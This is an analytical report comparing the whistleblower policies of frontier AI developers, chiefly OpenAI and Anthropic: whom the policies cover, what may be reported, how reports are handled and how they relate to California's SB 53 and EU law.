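OpenAI's whistleblower policy allows employees to report "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", the company's frontier safety policy. An employee who learns that a model was launched without a safety test has to read the framework itself to find out whether the test was compulsory. For general rules on conduct, the whistleblower policy refers employees to a Behavior Spec and to employee handbooks, but it gives a public link only for the code that applies to suppliers. For people who work for a contractor, their own employer's code may apply in addition to OpenAI's rules or instead of them. OpenAI treats taking documents outside its IT system as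 misconduct unless the law protects it, so employees should check their confidentiality agreements before copying any evidence.

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements showed why the contracts matter. Anyone who knew about the company's hotline in April 2024 but not its exit terms would have overestimated how freely staff could speak. An employee can check her own contract, and a board member can ask to see the standard terms. Journalists and legislators often can't do either, so they should be slow to conclude from a good published policy that staff are well protected.

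### OpenAI

OpenAI's policy grew from three pages in October 2024 to 13 in the 12 January 2026 revision. The revision added a category for AI safety concerns, definitions, deadlines for replying to people who make reports, and an appendix of rules for the European Union, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

OpenAI's 2026 policy is longer than the 2024 version but omits some of its provisions. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited its personnel from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The main text of the 2026 policy has no such prohibition. Instead, OpenAI assures staff that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. This technical protection is useful, but a manager could still guess who wrote a report from its contents. OpenAI also dropped a request that staff not conduct their own investigations, which may help people who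 want to gather evidence before they report. Someone who raised a concern in 2025 did so under the earlier text, so employees should keep a dated copy of whichever version applies when they report.

The revised whistleblower policy also names the Preparedness Framework, which the 2024 version did not. OpenAI now gives noncompliance with the framework as its first example of an AI safety concern. An intentional breach of the framework could also count as misconduct, which OpenAI handles under a different procedure.

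### Anthropic

Anthropic began with its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The second version, which took effect on 15 October 2024, gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. But for more than a year Anthropic did not publish the detailed rules behind the channel. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, compared companies in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It found that Anthropic had described its main reporting channels online but had no public whistleblower policy. Anthropic told the institute that it planned to share more soon.

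Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy the following month, but only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to AIWI, Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate, broader policies, which it had not published at that point. An employee who suspects fraud therefore can't rely on the published policy, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic protects her as well as it protects someone who reports an RSP breach.

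Anthropic revised the published policy within months. Anthropic (2026) states that it released the new version internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The public version was therefore out of date for more than three weeks. The update added reporting channels, gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP, and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP.

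An employee also has to distinguish the RSP from the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) describes the policy as voluntary and explains that the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A breach of the RSP is therefore not automatically a breach of California law. An employee who reports a skipped safeguard probably has statutory protection if the safeguard appears in both documents. If it appears only in the RSP, she may have only Anthropic's own promise, unless the danger is serious enough for SB 53 to protect her report on that ground. She should check both documents before she describes the problem to anyone as a violation of law.

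### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a whistleblower policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Outsiders know about their rules only from codes of conduct and survey answers.

Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff. The Future of Life Institute found that the code lists channels for raising concerns, bans retaliation, and applies to both employees and the extended workforce (contractors, vendors' staff and others who are not employees). Google also gave the institute details about investigations and confidentiality that are not in the code. In Fortune (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, named Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an improvement, although Google had not published the policy or explained why not. He was probably referring to Google's greater willingness to answer questions about it.

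Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. Meta does publish its harassment policy and a link to its integrity line, so outsiders can see where a report would go but not the rules for handling it. Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not answer the institute's survey in late 2025. It had answered by the summer of 2026, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence gathered until 3 June.

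xAI, which develops the Grok models, went the other way. It answered both surveys in 2025 but is not among the companies the institute lists as respondents in 2026. It has stated publicly that its employees have protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", which covers far less than a typical whistleblower policy. In its answers of July 2025 to the Future of Life Institute, xAI disclosed that its internal policy did not allow for anonymous reports. Few companies would volunteer that in a code of conduct, so the surveys can reveal more than the documents companies choose to publish. But an employee should not treat a survey answer as a substitute for the policy. The questions were mostly multiple choice, the company assessed itself, and it may have changed its rules since.

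Google and xAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to make whistleblower policies readily available to workers. A page on the company's internal network may be enough to meet this requirement, so they may not publish the policies.

### Mistral, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

The French developer Mistral has disclosed that it has a whistleblower policy but not its contents, according to *AI Companies*, a web page from AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies. Mistral's staff in the EU can still rely on the EU whistleblower directive.

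Despite its size, Microsoft appears in neither AIWI's comparison nor the institute's. Anyone assessing Microsoft has to start from the company's own code of conduct and safety framework, without an outside inventory to check them against.

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba has disclosed the most. Its code of ethics mentions internal whistleblower rules, directs employees to a compliance officer and prohibits retaliation. The copy that the Future of Life Institute cites comes from a 2014 SEC filing and covers breaches of law and company policy, but nothing specific to AI. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in both 2025 surveys. It took part in the 2026 survey, but the institute still found no clear whistleblowing channel at the company. The institute urged all three companies to establish and publicise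 a policy.

| Company | Whistleblower policy | Other public documents that bear on reporting | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public: 3 pages in October 2024, 13 pages since January 2026 | Preparedness Framework, supplier code | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public for RSP breaches only: December 2025, update posted March 2026 | RSP 3.4, Frontier Compliance Framework | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Google's code of conduct | January 2026 |
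| Meta | Not public | Code of conduct, harassment policy, integrity line | January 2026 |
| xAI | Not public | Statement on reports to government agencies | January 2026 |
| Mistral | Not public | Acknowledgement that a policy exists | December 2025 |
| Alibaba | Not public | Code of ethics | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | June 2026 |
| Z.ai | None found | None found | June 2026 |

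### Commitments written into a safety policy

Most companies put their promises to whistleblowers in staff rules, which management can usually change without telling anyone outside. Anthropic has also put some of its promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 commits the company to maintaining a process for anonymous reports of noncompliance, protecting the people who use it, and not imposing non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The last commitment gives outsiders some information about contracts they can't see.

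A commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to drop quietly, because the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic reviews its compliance regularly and commissions an outside review about once a year.

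The outside review covers the RSP's "main procedural commitments", but Anthropic does not specify whether these include the reporting process. The review also assesses procedure rather than outcomes, so a reviewer might confirm that staff had a channel for reports and that the board received its quarterly updates without examining whether the company handled a particular report properly.

None of this prevents Anthropic from changing the policy. It issued five versions of the RSP between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The board must consult the Trust on amendments but does not need its consent, and Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, which leaves employees no time to object. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger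 thresholds. Such a pledge is central to a safety policy, and companies can withdraw the policy's promises to whistleblowers in the same way.

The change log gives the least detail about the biggest change, version 3.0, which it describes only as a "comprehensive rewrite" with a link to a separate explanation. Anthropic's web page offers a marked-up comparison with the previous text for each of the next three versions but not for 3.0, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves to see exactly how the rewrite affected whistleblowers. Anthropic describes the new governance commitments as similar to the old ones, and no later entry in the log mentions a change to the reporting process.

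Changes elsewhere in a safety policy can also affect whistleblowers. The RSP requires Anthropic to write Risk Reports assessing the dangers of its models and to publish them with some passages removed. Anthropic expects employees who have read the full report to speak up if the public version is misleading. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the full report. Version 3.4 of the RSP guarantees it to only 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff get a copy with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but it means fewer people can notice if the public version omits something important.

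The RSP requires board approval for changes to itself but not for changes to the separate policy that contains the detailed reporting rules, so those details are easier to change than the general commitment behind them.

### The Publish Your Policies campaign

In late July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, AIWI launched its campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its backers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025).

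The campaign asks companies, at a minimum, to publish their whistleblower policy, including whom it protects, how investigations work and whether it gives individuals enforceable rights. AIWI calls this Level 1. Level 2 adds evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them. AIWI counts OpenAI as reaching Level 1, although its assessment found no binding language on enforceability in OpenAI's policy. Its ratings are therefore best read as a record of which companies have published a policy, rather than which have met every item on the list.

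AIWI's best argument for publishing these policies is that some employees are afraid to ask about them. Many of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and a former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size, and people willing to talk to a whistleblower charity may trust their employers less than most. But the argument doesn't depend on how common the fear is. An employee can read a public policy without anyone at work finding out, and a job applicant can read it before signing a contract.

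AIWI also argues that companies would lose little by publishing their reporting procedures, since these contain no trade secrets. The chip-equipment maker ASML, the brewer Heineken and the bank ABN Amro all publish theirs.

Anthropic published its partial policy five months into the campaign. OpenAI, which says it had already begun its rewrite, followed a month later. AIWI had asked employees of the company that sent the cease-and-desist letter whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help that company before and after the launch. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

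Few companies have given reasons for keeping their policies private. When the Future of Life Institute asked xAI in July 2025, xAI's full answer was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, because OpenAI published the policy for its own workers without extending it to anyone else. Google DeepMind and Meta had given no public explanation by November 2025.

Trade secrets come up more often, but in the debate over whistleblower laws. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, support one such law, SB 53. The trade-secret objection concerns what an employee might disclose under a law's protection, so it does not justify hiding the address of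 a hotline or the deadline for a reply.

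## Who may report and what they may report

A whistleblower policy helps someone only if it covers both that person and the subject of the report. OpenAI's policy covers a wide range of subjects but, outside Europe, excludes people who no longer work there. Anthropic's published policy covers a single subject and is unclear on whether it covers anyone other than employees and board members.

### The people each policy covers

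OpenAI's policy applies to "OpenAI Personnel", meaning employees, agents, interns, members of the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". The right to report doesn't depend on seniority or role, so a salesperson has the same right as a safety researcher.

OpenAI's policy may not protect former employees from retaliation. It defines retaliation as adverse action against "you", meaning OpenAI Personnel, and the definition of that term doesn't mention former employees, who no longer provide services. The policy also prohibits retaliation against "anyone who raises concerns in good faith". A former employee could argue that "anyone" has its ordinary meaning, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument because OpenAI could point to its definitions.

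The European Union appendix to OpenAI's policy also covers former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers and people who help someone else to report. It protects them only where EU whistleblower law requires it, and only in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees, so it mostly restates rights they already have. A researcher who leaves a large enough office in Ireland keeps some protection, but one who leaves the San Francisco office is no longer covered by the policy's definition.

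Contractors count as Personnel under OpenAI's policy, but according to a footnote, the extended workforce should report to their own employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. That employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". The footnote is in the section on misconduct, and the section on AI safety has no equivalent, so a contractor who is worried about how a model behaves can reasonably go straight to OpenAI.

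Anthropic's policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as quoted by AIWI, is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members". Naming board members is unusual, and OpenAI does so only in its EU appendix. Anthropic also encourages other people to report. AIWI thought research partners and organisations that evaluate models could probably use the channel, but could not tell exactly how far the policy covered them or the extended workforce. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but its published summary of the revision mentions no change to who is covered.

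Anthropic encourages outside evaluators to report concerns, but they don't know whether it has promised to protect them by continuing to work with them afterwards. People who have left the company are in a similar position, and should ask it in writing whether the policy covers them before relying on it.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it protected former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers and people who assist whistleblowers, with no limitations for former employees or contractors. Google DeepMind claimed to protect the same groups, but gave former employees and contractors fewer reporting channels. These answers don't settle what the companies' policies promise, because AIWI still found the scope of Anthropic's published policy unclear, and nobody outside Google can check how Google defines any of these groups.

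### Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI sorts reports into two categories. Misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or leaks, is conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or that creates a health and safety risk in the workplace. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society", whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

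OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include weak safeguards against known misuse, biased outputs, features that could enable fraud, and gaps in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its flaws. This category is far wider than catastrophic risk under SB 53. It would include a researcher's fear that a chatbot feeds users' delusions, but the California law would probably not protect that researcher.

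OpenAI's 2026 policy counts only "intentional violations" of the company's AI safety policies as Misconduct. The 2024 policy listed violations of these policies among the concerns to report, without mentioning intent. Under the 2026 policy, a team leader who knows that a test is compulsory and orders a launch without it commits Misconduct. If the team left the test out because it misread the rules, the omission is an AI Safety Concern. So is a launch that followed every rule but went ahead despite alarming results.

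OpenAI investigates reports of Misconduct to find out whether somebody broke a rule. For an AI Safety Concern, it checks whether the right people are making the decisions and have enough information, and it expressly does not treat this check as a formal investigation.

An employee who discovers that a test is missing will rarely know why. OpenAI's definition of good faith requires only a reasonable belief that Misconduct "may have occurred", and the company asks people who are unsure to report anyway. The employee can therefore describe the omission, say she doesn't know whether it was intentional, and ask the company to consider it as possible Misconduct.

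An employee may not need to show that a violation was intentional. OpenAI's definition of Misconduct includes violations of law, whether or not anyone intended them. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its published framework, so forgetting a test that the framework requires may still count as Misconduct. But OpenAI also lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an AI Safety Concern, so an employee who wants a formal investigation has reason to say in her report that she thinks the company has violated SB 53.

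### Anthropic's single subject

Anthropic's employees can also raise concerns that don't involve a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to the company's Transparency Hub, a web page on its voluntary commitments, they can use an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for potential RSP violations. Anthropic gives a general assurance on the page that staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. But it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous, so employees with other concerns may have to give their names.

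The RSP also doesn't cover every danger that Anthropic has promised to manage. Its capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. If Anthropic skipped a cyber test that appears only in the compliance framework, it could break California law without breaching the RSP, and the published whistleblower policy would not cover a report about the skipped test. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous process for such reports, so Anthropic presumably has one under another policy.

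Anthropic's survey answers suggest that its unpublished policies are broader than its published one. In July 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblower policy covered violations of law, credible safety concerns even when no rule was broken, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do. The policy it published five months later covers these only when they also breach the RSP. The survey answers are consistent with the published policy if the unpublished policies cover the rest, but a job applicant cannot confirm that they do.

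Google DeepMind ticked the same subjects as Anthropic, xAI ticked only violations of law, and OpenAI ticked everything except misleading communications. OpenAI's omission is less serious now that SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because OpenAI's policy covers violations of law.

### How a weaker safety policy leaves less to report

A breach occurs when a company doesn't follow its own rules. If the company relaxes a rule, an employee can no longer report the same conduct as a breach, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

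Anthropic's changes to its RSP have affected what employees could report as noncompliance. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. A new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, so an employee who saw a four-month gap between evaluations could have reported a breach under the old text but not under the new one. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Before the amendment, an employee who discovered that a skilled colleague could steal a model's weights would have had a stronger case that the company was not complying.

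Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. An employee who saw work continue without those safeguards could report a broken commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new version, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" but correctly notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Revising a rule openly is different from breaking it, but an employee who objects to the same conduct today has to identify a narrower commitment that the company has broken or raise the matter as a safety concern.

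Anthropic argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality evaluations. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which expanded what staff can report, since an employee can now cite a misleading Risk Report as a breach. Anyone reporting a breach should check which version was in force on the day of the conduct.

A company can also narrow a rule by explaining what it meant. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached the "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place. The company replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded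 that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

An OpenAI employee who had read the framework as the Midas Project did and reported a breach would have had a strong claim to good faith, because she did not have to be right and OpenAI has admitted that the text was unclear. Someone who raises the same point about a later model will find good faith harder to show, because OpenAI can now cite its clarification.

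By weakening its framework, a company can reduce both the breaches of its own rules and the violations of law that its staff could report. SB 53 limits this only a little. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards in it. Reports of catastrophic danger under SB 53 and AI Safety Concerns at OpenAI don't depend on the framework. Anthropic's published policy has no equivalent, so changes to the RSP affect its coverage more.

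### Four coverage cases

Suppose a staffing agency places a tester at OpenAI, and she learns that OpenAI staff have launched a model without an evaluation that the Preparedness Framework requires. The policy covers both her and the subject of her report. Under the footnote, she does not have to go to the agency first, because OpenAI employees are involved. If the agency's own staff had skipped the evaluation and she wanted to report it as misconduct, she would normally have to start with the agency, which might fear losing OpenAI as a client.

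Anthropic's published policy would cover the missing evaluation if the RSP required it. The tester could probably report it, but AIWI's doubts about the extended workforce apply to her.

SB 53's whistleblower section does not protect a worker whom a staffing agency has placed at OpenAI, because it leaves out contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, lists their removal among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. California's general whistleblower statute may protect her. LaborLawCenter's *CA Whistleblowers Protection*, a copy of a workplace notice, quotes the state's definition of an employee as "any person employed by an employer", which includes the staffing agency's employees. If she reports a violation of SB 53 to a government agency and the staffing agency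 fires her for it, she may have a claim against the staffing agency. It is less clear that she has a claim against OpenAI if it only ends her placement.

Whether a policy covers someone can depend on whether they report before or after leaving the company. Suppose a researcher leaves in March and realises in June that the company never dealt with a dangerous result she had found. If she had reported it before leaving, either OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy could have covered her as an employee. In June, she falls outside OpenAI's main definition of who is covered. Anthropic's published policy is vague about former employees, although the company told the Future of Life Institute that it protected them. She can still report to OpenAI through the Integrity Line, whose address is in the published policy, but she can't be confident that the promise against retaliation applies to her.

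The California law is also unclear about former employees. Its definition of a covered employee, reproduced by FindLaw, does not mention them. A researcher who reported while employed and was later fired can argue that she was covered both when she reported and when she was fired. She would have a much weaker case if she first reported after leaving.

When OpenAI announced its revised policy, it said that confidentiality agreements bind both current and former employees, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. Former employees outside the EU therefore still have a duty of confidentiality, but the policy does not clearly give them a way to raise concerns. The open letter of June 2024 asked for an anonymous process for both current and former employees. The main text of OpenAI's policy falls short of this request because it does not clearly cover former employees.

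A researcher may think a launch is reckless even though the company has run every required test and met every threshold, because she believes the tests miss a serious danger. At OpenAI, this is an AI Safety Concern. She must reasonably believe that it "needs to be further addressed", which is easier to show than that the launch would cause harm. She would do well to explain what the decision-makers overlooked, not only that she disagrees.

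At Anthropic, she has no RSP breach to report. She could raise her concern in the general forum, or use the informal inquiry route to check whether she has missed a rule. If she thinks the Risk Report understates the danger, she should raise that instead, since a misleading report could itself violate the RSP. SB 53 protects her only if her job makes her a covered employee and the danger meets the law's narrow definition of catastrophic.

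An engineer outside the safety teams might notice, while fixing a billing system, that a monitoring safeguard has been off for a month. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic restricts reporting to safety staff. OpenAI's policy covers him whether or not the safeguard was compulsory, while Anthropic's covers him if its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the safeguard.

A worker who reports that a safeguard was off probably isn't a covered employee under SB 53. Late amendments may have made coverage harder to argue, because they limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and covered employees are defined by their responsibility for such incidents. But SB 53's whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, leaves the worker's rights under the general whistleblower statute intact. The law protects the report if the safeguard was part of the company's published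 framework; otherwise the worker has only the company's promise not to retaliate.

OpenAI does not restrict its anonymous channel to particular employees. AIWI infers that the company may regard all of them, including engineers, as covered by SB 53, but this reads too much into the policy. A company can open its hotline to everyone without accepting that everyone has a right to sue, and a court would still have to apply the statute's definition of a covered employee.

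### How wide coverage should be

The main argument for covering many people is that people outside the safety team may also see evidence of danger. An engineer working on the billing system may be the only person who notices that a safeguard is off. Contractors may run the safety tests. Former employees know what happened while they were there and can speak without worrying about performance reviews.

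A policy that covers a wide range of subjects also spares people from classifying a problem before they report it. An investigator may need weeks to establish whether a missing test is an intentional breach, an accident or a violation of law. If protection depends on the answer, the employee bears the risk of guessing wrong. AIWI warns that unclear policies can lead people to stay silent when they would have been protected, or to speak up when they have no protection.

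The argument for limits is that disagreement over policy is not wrongdoing. Frontier AI companies constantly make decisions under uncertainty, and well-informed colleagues will disagree about them. If every researcher who lost an argument could start an investigation, people could be accused of misconduct for reasonable decisions, and launch decisions could be reopened repeatedly. Managers might also hesitate to criticise poor work by anyone who had objected to a launch. OpenAI therefore asks staff to consider whether a decision "was made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate".

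This is a good reason to limit who can be investigated, but not who can speak safely. OpenAI largely makes this distinction by treating safety concerns as a separate category. An employee can challenge a launch without accusing anyone, and the promise against retaliation still applies. Anthropic's published policy ties protection to a breach of the RSP, so it doesn't cover a researcher who believes the RSP itself is inadequate.

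OpenAI's questions have a weakness, though, because people can decide in good faith, after careful debate, and still share a mistaken assumption. The employee who spots it may have no complaint about how they reached the decision, and may not have been present to judge the process.

The argument about disagreement also doesn't justify leaving out former employees. If a company skipped a test, that is true whether or not the person reporting it still works there. Companies may have practical reasons to give former staff fewer channels, as Google DeepMind does, since former staff no longer have a manager or an HR contact. But OpenAI already has to protect former employees in parts of the EU, and it could do the same elsewhere by adding two words to its definition of Personnel.

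## What happens to a report and who controls it

Suppose a researcher reports that her company launched a model without an evaluation that its frontier safety policy requires. The company then decides who reads her report, which question they try to answer and when they stop. At OpenAI, the outcome depends largely on how the company classifies the report, while at Anthropic it depends largely on the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who may have approved the launch himself.

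### The report at OpenAI

If the researcher thinks somebody broke a rule, she can tell her manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. If she has an AI Safety Concern, OpenAI prefers that she raise it in ordinary discussions about research or launches, but she can take it to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. The Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and tells the person who raised it the outcome.

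OpenAI does not specify who decides whether a missing evaluation counts as Misconduct or as an AI Safety Concern. Compliance presumably decides, since it oversees the review process.

For Misconduct, OpenAI describes seven steps:

1. **Acknowledge.** The company aims to confirm within two business days that it has received the report.
2. **Assign.** It checks for conflicts of interest and sends the report to a team. If the allegation is credible, an investigation team takes the lead, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal.
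3. **Fact-finding.** The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. **Analyze.** The investigator or another suitable team tries to determine whether anyone violated the law or company policy.
5. **Align.** The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then takes them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
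6. **Close.** The company tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue. It also promises an update within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances.
7. **Check.** For some reports, such as those about harassment or retaliation, it may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closure.

For an AI Safety Concern, Compliance and subject-matter experts check only whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance can then close the matter or escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on severe risks) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

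This review can end without anyone deciding whether OpenAI broke its own framework. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group knew that the evaluation was missing and let the launch go ahead. Compliance could find that the appropriate people had been involved and close the case, even if the framework didn't allow them to make that decision. A Misconduct investigator would have to determine whether it did.

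The researcher can make this outcome less likely by how she writes her report. An evaluation is meant to inform a decision, so she can argue that the people who approved the launch didn't have enough information, and explain what they would have learned from the missing test. She should also name the model, the test and the part of the framework that requires it, because OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report.

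### The report at Anthropic

An Anthropic researcher who isn't sure whether the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required the evaluation can use the informal inquiry route that Anthropic added in February 2026. However, only a report, not an inquiry, triggers the company's duties to investigate, keep a record and inform the board. If a colleague promises to look into her question, she should still file a report.

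She can report under her own name or anonymously, through a platform run by the vendor Navex. By default, the report goes to the RSO, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, according to AIWI. She can also choose another recipient, and version 3.4 of the RSP guarantees that the options include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

Anthropic must then investigate promptly, take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if it substantiates the report, and document its findings. The RSP does not name an investigator, but it lists "receiving and addressing reports" among the RSO's duties, which makes him the default choice.

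Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including those it did not substantiate. This is the best feature of its process, because nobody can keep a case from the board simply by dismissing it. But the RSP does not specify how much detail the directors receive, and they would learn little from an update that gave only the number of dismissed reports. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It may also inform the public but does not have to.

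The main weakness is that the RSO has several roles in the same case. He approves deployment decisions, interprets the RSP, and handles reports of violations. He and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A report about a missing evaluation will therefore often concern a launch that the RSO approved.

This could affect the outcome even if he acted in good faith. He might have decided when he approved the launch that the RSP did not require the evaluation, and still sincerely believe it. Version 3.4 leaves plenty of room for such judgements, since Anthropic states that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The researcher may have a stronger case if she can show that Anthropic failed to publish the risk analysis that the RSP expressly requires for a significantly more capable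 model.

The RSO should hear about reported problems because, unlike a director who meets the company a few times a year, he knows the policy well and has the authority to get a missing test run quickly. But these reasons don't justify letting him decide whether to close the case.

### Counting the days

The table compares the companies' deadlines with those in California's SB 53 and the EU whistleblower directive, counting from the day of the report.

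| Process | Acknowledgement | Update to the reporter | Outcome | Board informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Misconduct | Two business days (up to day 4 over a normal weekend), as an aim | Day 30, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline | At the company's discretion |
| OpenAI, AI Safety Concern | No deadline | No deadline | Notice when the review ends, no deadline | Only if the company escalates the concern |
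| Anthropic, RSP breach | No deadline in the RSP | No deadline in the RSP | Prompt investigation, no number of days | Quarterly, so by about day 92; promptly if substantiated and material |
| SB 53, anonymous process | No deadline | Monthly, so about days 30, 60 and 90 | No deadline | Quarterly, so by about day 92 |
| EU directive, internal report | Day 7 | Feedback by about day 99 | No separate deadline | No rule |

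The EU figure assumes the employer takes the full seven days to acknowledge the report and then the full three months to give feedback. An employer that acknowledges the report on the first day must give feedback about a week earlier.

AIWI counts the two-day and 30-day commitments among the major improvements in OpenAI's 2026 policy, and they do improve on the 2024 version, which promised no particular timing and offered feedback only at the company's discretion, to people who gave their names. But OpenAI lists both deadlines under Misconduct. If it treats the missing evaluation as an AI Safety Concern, it promises the researcher only that Compliance will follow up and tell her when the review is over.

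SB 53's monthly updates may fill this gap. If the researcher is a covered employee and uses the anonymous process to report a possible breach of the published framework, OpenAI must give her these updates however it classifies her report. The updates also matter if a Misconduct case lasts longer than a month, because OpenAI has set no further deadline after the update in the first month.

Other companies' deadlines are harder to check. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days, give updates within 30 and reach a final outcome within 90. It also claimed that reporters could escalate a case internally and to regulators if the company missed a deadline. These terms would be better than any in the table, but Google has not published the policy. xAI told the institute that it had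 no specific timelines.

None of these deadlines helps much when a launch is only days away. OpenAI could send its 30-day update three weeks after the model's release and still be on time. Neither OpenAI's policy nor the RSP's section on noncompliance reports provides for delaying a launch while a report is under investigation. A researcher who wants to stop a launch has to reach someone who can stop it, and will probably have to give up her anonymity.

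### What the person complained of can see and influence

If a report at OpenAI accuses the manager who led the launch, he will probably learn about it, because the investigator interviews the people involved. This is fair, since he may have an explanation, such as a colleague's assurance that the test had been completed. OpenAI tells others about the report only if they have a strict need to know.

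If a report concerns a launch, a manager who wanted it to go ahead should not be able to steer the case at the start, because OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator. But OpenAI does not mention another check when the investigator and "the appropriate manager" agree on the outcome. Separating investigation from discipline makes sense because it prevents the same person from both bringing and deciding the case, but the arrangement fails if the manager who decides on discipline also wanted the launch to go ahead.

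OpenAI describes no conflict-of-interest check for AI Safety Concerns. The subject-matter experts who advise Compliance could come from the team that prepared the launch, and AIWI could not tell whether OpenAI would ever use outside experts. For example, few people may understand a specialised test for biological risk, so the company's best-qualified expert may be the person who decided to skip it.

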